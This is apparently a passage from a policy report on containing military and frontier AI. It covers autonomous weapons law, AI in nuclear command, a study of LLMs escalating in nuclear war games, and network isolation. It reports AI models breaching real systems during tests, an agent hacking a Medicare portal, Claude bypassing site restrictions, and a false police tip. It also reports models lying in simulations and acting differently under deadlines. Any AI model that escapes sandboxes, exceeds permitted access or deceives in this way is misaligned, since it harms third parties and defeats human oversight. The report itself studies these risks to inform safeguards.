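The revision will have to deal with AI that isn't built into a weapon. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out operations in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall under the directive, because its categories describe individual weapons. Researchers at INSS, an institute of the US National Defense University, also consider the directive's scope insufficient for recent AI. This gap matters for staged containment because a general model is more likely to assign targets to many weapons than to be built into one.

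Several senators tried to write limits into law in the weeks around the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would have banned the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. Elissa Slotkin also had a proposal. Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), would have set requirements for human judgment in the use of force.

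The Senate Armed Services Committee mostly adopted a fourth text, by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, along with substantial parts of Kelly's. It put the result into its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The draft prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting.

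The draft is much less strict about other weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it as forbidding AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This is the directive's standard, which permits autonomous weapons, so calling the draft a ban on killer robots overstates its restrictions. The Arms Control Association reads the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and notes that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

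The useful parts would require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. They would also require the military to keep records of how each system selected its targets and a central register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work as expected, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

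None of this was law in early December. The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass. Basumallik and colleagues had cautioned in July that the final wording on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from the drafts. They also found that the Senate draft did not directly address the waiver, which determines how much the other provisions would matter in a war.

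### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the four companies with $200 million Pentagon awards, tried to keep its own government from using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its terms allowed many military uses but excluded these weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, and wanted to withhold access until they were reliable enough. He did not reject such weapons on principle, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models.

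The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It held that the law and its own policies already governed autonomous weapons, and that a supplier should not add rules. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an enemy might exploit.

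OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The agreement made lawful use the general standard and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and three months later the president ordered it to write a new version.

Anthropic challenged the label in court. The case was about how the government may treat a supplier, and even a complete victory would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

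The June memorandum then made the government's position policy for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last at most a year. The White House wants to prevent suppliers from cutting off the armed forces the way they can close the account of a customer who connects a model to a robot arm.

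The government has a reasonable argument. A commander has a serious problem if software might stop working in the middle of a battle because a company disapproves of the battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But the developer usually knows most about how its model fails, and under the memorandum it has little power to act on that knowledge once the military has the model.

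A developer can therefore refuse to supply its own model, at considerable harm to itself, but it can't keep the military from using AI in weapons while a competitor is willing to sell. Premise 3 of the argument for staged containment, that people decide which channels exist, remains true here, but those people are in the government. Anthropic's refusal may have affected Congress more than the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law connects the dispute to the Senate draft, which covers both of Anthropic's concerns, lethal force and the surveillance of people in the United States.

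### Why armed forces want autonomy

The most immediate reason is jamming. An operator's approval usually reaches the drone by radio, and both sides in Ukraine jam radio links heavily. A drone that needs approval is useless when it can't receive it, so engineers program the drone to make the last decisions itself. The V2U can reportedly operate where jamming makes radio control impossible. According to a 2021 United Nations report, government forces in Libya may have used Turkish Kargu-2 drones without a data connection to an operator to attack supply convoys and retreating fighters. The manufacturer disputes that the drones were autonomous.

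Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets a person control the drone until impact.

Speed matters most in defence. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile, and several missiles can arrive together. The Department of Defense therefore exempts supervised defensive systems from the senior review.

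The number of drones may be the hardest pressure to resist in keeping weapons under human control. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check a target properly. If ten drones each find a target at the same moment, the operator can check them all in five minutes. With a hundred drones it takes 50 minutes, and most of the targets will have moved. The army can train more operators, let them check less carefully or let the drones decide. Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single human operator, which rules out training more operators.

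The Pentagon is now organising itself around large numbers of drones. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. Paying a trained person to watch every cheap drone would undercut that cost advantage. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed naval vessels and on standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones.

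In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is the opposite of the judgment behind staged containment.

### Could autonomous weapons be lawful and more precise?

Defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to law and precedent as well as military necessity. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions, but it has no general rule that a person must approve each shot. Armies have also long used weapons far less selective than a drone with a camera, such as landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them.

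Autonomy could also make some attacks more accurate. A drone that loses its radio link may crash anywhere, but with onboard vision it may still recognise and hit its target. Software doesn't act out of fear or revenge, and its makers can program it to call off an attack when its confidence is low. The June memorandum promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but gives no figures.

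However, a drone can aim accurately and still choose the wrong truck. Whether a fighter is surrendering, or whether a strike is worth the likely civilian deaths, depends on context that a camera may not capture. Unlike one soldier's misjudgment, a flaw in shared software can cause the same mistake across thousands of drones. It may also be unclear who is responsible, as in Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, where the commander approved a target that no longer existed in that form. Human Rights Watch wants national laws and a new treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

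The case for autonomous weapons is strongest when the target is clearly military and no civilians are near, as when a ship's gun shoots down a missile over open sea, and weakest when a weapon searches for people in a town. The strong cases need only narrow software, since intercepting a missile does not require a model that can also write contracts and plan a campaign. Armed forces could therefore have much of the autonomy they want without giving a general AI control of any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz nevertheless expect contractors to add the most advanced general models to their existing military tools. Those tools include the software that assigns drones their tasks, where one model could direct many weapons at once.

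## Keeping AI out of nuclear command

Governments that disagree about autonomous drones mostly agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under staged containment, nuclear command is the clearest case of a channel that should stay closed at every stage, because one mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. But the long process leading to a launch decision already depends on computers, and an AI could influence it at many points without any power to launch a missile.

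### Authority and means

American doctrine has two similar names for two different things. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising it: the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, complains that people often confuse the two. He is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. He lists five functions of NC2:

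- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and changing the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making: reviewing whether to use nuclear weapons, and consulting about it.
- Force direction: carrying out the decisions, including decisions to stop an attack or disable weapons.

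A rule that only a person may order a launch protects human authority over that decision, but it doesn't keep AI out of the systems used to make it and carry it out. A president could keep every legal power over the arsenal while AI software wrote every report the president relied on.

### From warning to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system would respond to an imagined Russian first strike. The warning would probably come first from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, then from ground radars. The military wants both because they work on different physical principles, so the same thing is unlikely to cause errors in both. Software already does much of the detecting and tracking. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was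 developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks.

Officers then assess whether the attack is real. People still do most of this work, but the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. The role of software would then move from detecting objects to interpreting them.

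If the warning looks credible, the command centre at the Pentagon sets up a conference between the president, commanders and advisers. A military aide who accompanies the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president chooses from prepared strikes or from options planners have adapted to the crisis. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less, so the president might have only a few minutes to choose. Shanahan notes that in other crises leaders could have days or weeks.

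Only the president can give the order. Advisers can object but cannot veto it. The president proves that the order is genuine by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre then sends the crews a short encrypted message, which they compare with codes in their safes. On land, two officers in an underground control centre turn their launch keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere has to do the same. On a submarine, several officers have to cooperate.

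People act at every important step, but most of them do not check whether the attack is real. The missile crews check only that the order is authentic. If a false warning convinces the president to launch, the order will be authentic, so the later safeguards will not stop it.

Nobody outside the governments knows how much AI their nuclear command systems contain. In 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon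 to ordinary planning, intelligence and office work, though work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. These accounts are compatible if AI is spreading fastest in the systems around nuclear command, as Shanahan expected.

### What governments have promised

The table compares three American commitments, two of them shared with China. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text of the US law. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) quotes China's version of what Presidents Biden and Xi said in November 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi in a television interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

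| | Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wording | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | "maintain human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" |
| What it covers | How weapons function, how crews verify orders, and human action in carrying out the president's decisions | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions in general, and autonomy in "major military actions" |
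| Does it bind? | It is US policy, written into law, but has no penalty or enforcement procedure | No | Bessent mentioned no binding text |
| Can anyone verify it? | Congress can question the Pentagon; foreign governments have to take its word | No inspections | Bessent mentioned no inspections |
| Has China confirmed it? | Does not apply | Yes, it published its own wording | Unclear; Reuters reported only Bessent's account |

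Section 1638 protects only "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", such as a crew turning its keys. It does not regulate how the president reaches those decisions, and it names early warning as an area where AI offers opportunities. The commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, promised more in a 2025 statement that Hays quotes, saying that a human would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" should include early warning, but the promise is executive policy, which a later administration could change without asking Congress. Even the Senate's draft ban on AI launch decisions would not go as far as the commander's promise, since it left out a proposed ban on AI targeting.

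The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers all military decisions but uses a weaker word, "involved". An officer who approves an AI's recommendation after a two-second glance is involved, though few people would say the officer is in control. In Bessent's wording, the AI makes the decisions. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, although a nuclear strike is presumably a major military action. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a common text.

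Governments have been reluctant to go beyond such statements. According to Shanahan, a draft of the US State Department's declaration on responsible military AI said that states should maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The published declaration did not mention nuclear weapons. Lin cites promises by the United States, Britain, France and China, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

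Lin also thinks that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with intrusive inspections, because the software is as hard to check as a drone's. An inspector would have to examine the code while it was running, and a government that wanted to cheat could easily disguise the code's purpose.

A promise about launch authority still has some value. A head of state has a strong selfish reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does, and a public statement makes it easier for officials to resist a bad proposal. Promises about early warning are less likely to hold, because each side wants faster or more accurate assessments for itself.

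### Influence without authority

Shanahan thinks the gravest danger, automated launch authority, is well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI in the systems leaders use to understand what is happening. He repeated this concern in his September 2026 remarks on *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, saying the most consequential risks may come from AI changing the information environment, speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true". He also warned about AI that acts on people's behalf, having written in 2025 that AI agents pose "enormous risks" to nuclear operations.

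These systems are difficult to isolate from AI. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information into them. For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on Russian troop movements. Another office might include the summary in a regional assessment, which a third office then uses to interpret a satellite warning. By the time the president hears that Russia seems to be preparing for war, nobody present may know that a language model contributed to that judgement. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, but this would help only if the officials knew about that use.

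Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, makes such errors harder to catch. Shanahan expects it to be worst when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and everyone is under extreme stress, all of which are true during a nuclear warning. Enemies could exploit this bias by feeding false data into the sensors or faking recordings of political leaders.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that keeping a person in the loop gives less protection than people suppose. The protection depends on the person checking the machine independently, which they cannot do if their information also comes from the machine. Lin describes a hypothetical chain, fully automated from satellites and radars through to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, who then decides. A human is still in the loop, but the leader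 has only the AI's output to base the decision on.

Presidents already depend on machines to detect distant missile launches, and officers have trusted satellite data for decades. AI adds two risks. A radar display shows tracks, which officers have learned to doubt, whereas a language model can present a finished interpretation in fluent prose and leave out details that don't fit. AI could also weaken the protection that comes from having two independent kinds of sensor. If the same model interprets both the satellite and radar data, a single error in the model could make the two sources falsely agree.

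Hays raises a related problem with certification. The military formally certifies that the satellites that now give the first warning will perform as intended, even in an attack. It has no settled way to certify large networks of commercial and military sensors whose data AI would combine, so the system with better information might be the one whose reliability nobody can demonstrate.

AI in weapons and sensors outside nuclear command can also influence a launch decision. Lin imagines a country that lets an AI attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, their owner could take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The worry is realistic because, as Hays notes, American satellites built for nuclear communications carry mostly conventional traffic in practice. Lin and Shanahan also discuss AI that helps find submarines. A country that believes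 its submarines are no longer hidden may feel pressure to launch early, even if it uses no AI in its own command system.

Conventional war offers some early evidence, though it is hard to interpret. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in its 2026 war against Iran, and Agahi says this made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike does not show that AI chose the school, since officers have also bombed the wrong buildings because of bad information when no AI was involved, but faster targeting leaves less time to find such errors.

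### Three false alarms

There is no record of an AI contributing to a nuclear false alarm. The best available evidence comes from three Cold War incidents in which simpler computers reported attacks and people doubted the warnings.

On 9 November 1979, American warning displays showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a working computer. Fighters took off and bomber crews prepared. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

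Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have judged this attack to be real. A good training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce, so the way to detect the error is to look outside the data. Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. If it received data directly from the sensors, it might have noticed the contradiction sooner than the officers did. If it received data from the computer with the tape, it would have written a clear and confident summary of an attack that was not happening, and the officers would have needed a reason to ring the radar stations despite that summary.

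Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But displays at other command posts did not match, and officers at the warning centre found no sign of missiles in their sensor data. The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The warning centre constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and the chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two.

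An AI could well have helped here. Agahi points to systems that identify broken equipment from unusual patterns in sensor data, and a count that jumps from 2 to 200 without any matching radar tracks should be easy to flag. But an AI summary could also have hidden the best clue, the mismatched numbers on different screens that helped make the officers suspicious. A model that had to give every command post the same best estimate might have resolved the mismatch before anyone saw it.

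The Soviet incident came closest to depending on one person's judgement. On 26 September 1983, as David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, the top level on its scale. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was not certain. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the military had rushed the satellites into service, and radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

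Petrov's first reason came from general knowledge about war, which a narrow warning system did not have. Today's language models do have it, and one might have written that a five-missile attack made no strategic sense. But it might also have given a plausible explanation for five missiles, such as an attempt to destroy the Soviet leadership before the main attack. Petrov's other two reasons concerned the reliability of the warning system. To doubt an AI summary in the same way, an officer would need to know which sensors the AI had used, what the summary left out and how often the AI had been wrong.

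The people who caught the errors in these incidents had access to evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. An AI summary would be much safer if the officers could still see the raw data and speak to the sensor stations, and if someone whose work did not depend on the summary had to confirm it. The incidents do not prove that people are better than AI at detecting false alarms. Someone loaded the tape by mistake in 1979, and another duty officer in 1983 might have reported the false alarm as a real attack.

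### The King's College London simulations

The most widely reported evidence on how modern AI might behave in a nuclear crisis comes from Kenneth Payne at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

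The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of an enemy first strike and a threat to the government's survival. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both models moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and it told only the affected side that the change was accidental.

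News reports made Payne's figure of 95% famous. He uses it for two separate results. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as threats and alerts. Also in 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use against military forces. A single use by either player in a game of perhaps 20 turns was enough to count. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the finding as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which wrongly suggests that almost every decision was a nuclear attack.

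Each model's own rate was lower. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program's accidents escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

The effect of deadlines may matter more than the 95% figure. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it used them every time and won three quarters of the games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look unusually peaceful. This is a problem for staged containment, because a model could build a good record in calm conditions and then behave quite differently in the few minutes after a missile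 warning.

The study has serious limits as a forecast. It used only twenty-one games and three models that are now out of date. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of one from the other. The rules also favoured escalation, since the side that took the more aggressive action on a turn generally gained territory. No humans played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

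Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". His results are more relevant to AI as an adviser. A model that treats a small nuclear strike as a normal way to avoid losing could put it near the top of a list of options, and a tired human adviser might not notice how much the model's assumptions had shaped the list.

### Would leaders delegate the choice?

Many experts consider the idea of an AI with launch authority a distraction. Lin says that no one has seriously proposed it, and calls the idea of giving the launch codes to ChatGPT a misleading caricature. AI Frontiers argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixated on it that they neglect more realistic threats. Leaders also have little to gain from giving an AI this power. A president who did so would lose control over the most important decision in the world and still get the blame for a mistake.

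This argument is a good reply to the fear that a government will simply connect a general AI to its missiles. It is less convincing as a claim that leaders never delegate nuclear decisions. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built the Perimeter system, which became operational in 1985, to delegate part of that decision.

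In Hoffman's account, the Soviet leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military leadership. If explosions had occurred and the system could not reach the military leadership, authority passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version, the "dead hand" of the book's title, but chose to keep the officers.

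Perimeter therefore delegated the launch decision to people, but machines helped determine when they received the power to make it. The officers would have sat underground with almost no information except what the system gave them, and Danzig considers that kind of human check weak. The system still had a reasonable purpose, because a leader who knew that retaliation would happen anyway had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and could wait to see whether the missiles were real.

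The same reasoning could tempt a government to automate more in future. If AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, leaders will have more reason to fear a disarming first strike and will want retaliation to be certain. Payne also cites experiments that found nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less opportunity to change their minds. Leaders probably won't hand over the decision to retaliate in normal times, but a government might if it expected to lose its leaders in the first few minutes of a war.

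### Low-risk uses

Since computers run throughout the nuclear enterprise, keeping AI out of all of it would be difficult and perhaps pointless. Lin observes that officials who write reports about nuclear weapons almost certainly use word processors that suggest the next word, and nobody objects to this use of AI. He proposes judging each use separately. An application is less risky if:

- little depends on it and a failure would have small consequences;
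- companies are already developing the same thing for commercial purposes;
- people have time to review the output;
- there are clear criteria for judging whether it works;
- operators can isolate it if it fails;
- they have ways to limit the damage.

Predicting when a missile part will wear out is a relatively safe use of AI, because airlines do similar work, a mechanic can inspect the part, and an unnecessary replacement costs only money. Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime has higher stakes but also leaves time for review. Using AI to summarise an incoming attack is much riskier. A false summary could be catastrophic, nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to test the system on, and the president would have to use the summary within minutes. Combining sensor data, which Lin counts among the possibly helpful uses, falls in between, and its risk depends heavily on whether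 people can still examine the separate sources.

AI may also strengthen human control of nuclear weapons. Lin suggests it could help control access to them, and Shanahan expects it to be valuable for their safety and security. An AI that detects an unusual attempt to enter a weapons store adds a safeguard, as long as guards still respond to threats it misses.

Lin's criteria would work well as a rule for setting the stages, because they give a reason to open some channels long before others. But they would need regular review, since a harmless planning tool can become part of a crisis system when someone connects its output to another program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct independent fail-safe reviews to look for ways weapons could be used by accident or without authorisation. It warns that older reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed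 and engineers can test them adequately, which may not be true of AI.

The most effective protection against a wrong AI summary may be a change in the nuclear forces. Land-based missiles in fixed silos create pressure to launch before an attack destroys them. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether it came from a person, an old computer or an AI. A president who could safely wait an hour would have time to ask where the summary came from. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

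## Cutting network connections at both ends

Besides nuclear command, an AI could remotely damage other critical systems that run on computers, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals. The usual suggestion for protecting them is to keep AI off the network. This can mean that the AI's developers isolate the AI, so that it has no route to anything outside, or that the operators of a critical system isolate that system, so that no AI has a route to it. In the simplest case, where a single cable connects one AI to one waterworks, disconnecting either end has the same effect.

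Cutting connections at both ends matters as soon as there is a second AI. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example runs its new model on air-gapped machines. This protects the local waterworks from that model, but not from a rival laboratory's model, a stolen copy, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Disconnecting the waterworks' pumps from every outside network protects it from all of these and from human hackers.

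### Who has to act

Only the few companies that train the most capable AIs would have to isolate them, at least until those companies start selling access. But every operator of a critical system would have to find and close its own network connections. The United States alone has about 150,000 public water systems, according to the Environmental Protection Agency, and many have only a handful of staff.

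Most of the attackers who worry these operators would not seek a laboratory's permission to use AI. In the year to May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it. It believed about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Such attackers may soon have very good AI even if every leading laboratory isolates its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. The institute adds that these findings do not show whether open-weight models will match the best models' large jumps in 2026.

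Isolating the AI still protects services that isolating critical systems would leave exposed. A shop's website, a newspaper's website or an online police tip line has to stay connected to be useful, and few governments would list it as critical. If a laboratory's experimental model might interfere with such sites, the laboratory should cut the model's network access.

### Degrees of isolation

A large model runs on many chips in a data centre, and the chips need a fast network among themselves. The model is isolated if nothing connects that internal network to the outside. Developers also usually separate the model from its tools. An agent's browser and command line run in a sandbox, a walled-off environment on some computer. "No internet access" often refers only to the sandbox, and a customer may still be talking to the model over the internet.

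The table goes from the strictest arrangement to the loosest.

| Degree | What can pass | Work that remains possible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Only what people carry in and out | Mathematics, writing, programming with installed software, analysis of stored data | People act on harmful output, or carry out a file that contains harmful code |
| One-way link inward | Data comes in and nothing goes out | The same work, plus following new research or live sensor readings | Outsiders feed the AI false or manipulative material |
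| One-way link outward | Reports go out and nothing comes back | Publishing forecasts or warnings from data already inside | Harmful output leaves before anyone reads it |
| Short list of permitted sites | Two-way traffic with chosen sites | Most programming, searches of a few databases, orders from an approved supplier | A permitted site passes messages on, or the list grows too long |
| Open internet | Two-way traffic with any site | Research on live websites, shopping, customer service | The AI reaches any badly protected system |

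Engineers can build a one-way link in hardware. The usual device, a data diode, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing to send light with, so no software can reverse the flow. But ordinary internet use needs traffic in both directions, because a computer has to request a page before receiving it. An AI behind an inward-only link can't request anything, so the laboratory would have to decide what to send, for example every new chemistry paper each night.

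A short list of permitted sites is the most useful compromise for programmers. OpenAI's Codex agents let users permit chosen sites and restrict the agent to read-only requests. But even a read-only request can send data out, because the address can contain text. Large code-sharing sites are also a problem because anyone can post on them. The list works best when it contains sites the laboratory runs itself, such as its own copy of common software libraries.

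Much of what people want from an AI needs little network access. The laboratory's model could plan a chemical reaction from a downloaded copy of the literature, and a chemist could order the ingredients. Isolation becomes burdensome when the work consists of dealing with the outside world, as with a shopping assistant, or when thousands of tasks a day would each need a person to carry something in or out.

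### What models did with live access

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

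Other companies had similar trouble. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. They usually got in by basic means, including exposed login details. A forgotten connection is especially dangerous in a hacking test because the model's task is to attack and it may treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise.

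Anthropic then added a program that watches for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it, or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also searched the records of recent tests. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigured sandboxes and models that exploited them, though without compromising anything outside. These results moderately support isolation as a technique. But the worst failures came from connections that the staff did not know about, which is a problem for premise 3, the assumption that people decide which channels exist.

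OpenAI's best-known incident was a breach of the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal in June 2026 and accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning stricter treatment of AI. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries among officials in Canberra too.

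Isolation at either end could have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have limited the agent to a list of sites that did not include the portal. The Australian authorities had to keep the statistics online, but they could have kept the non-public files on a machine that the website could not reach.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes a different kind of failure. Its staff had given Claude access to live websites, and Claude used it in ways they had not intended. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on the sites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

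In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). Such a delay can also mislead the people who decide on the next stage. If the laboratory had reviewed the model a month after the tip, it could have found a clean record and widened the model's access.

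Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, in effect ending a stage with fewer channels than it began with. One drawback is that tests on stored copies of websites show less about how a model treats a live site with real people behind it. The suspension also doesn't cover internal use, where some of the incidents occurred, or the consumer agents that companies sell to be online all day.

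### How power, water and nuclear sites separate their controls

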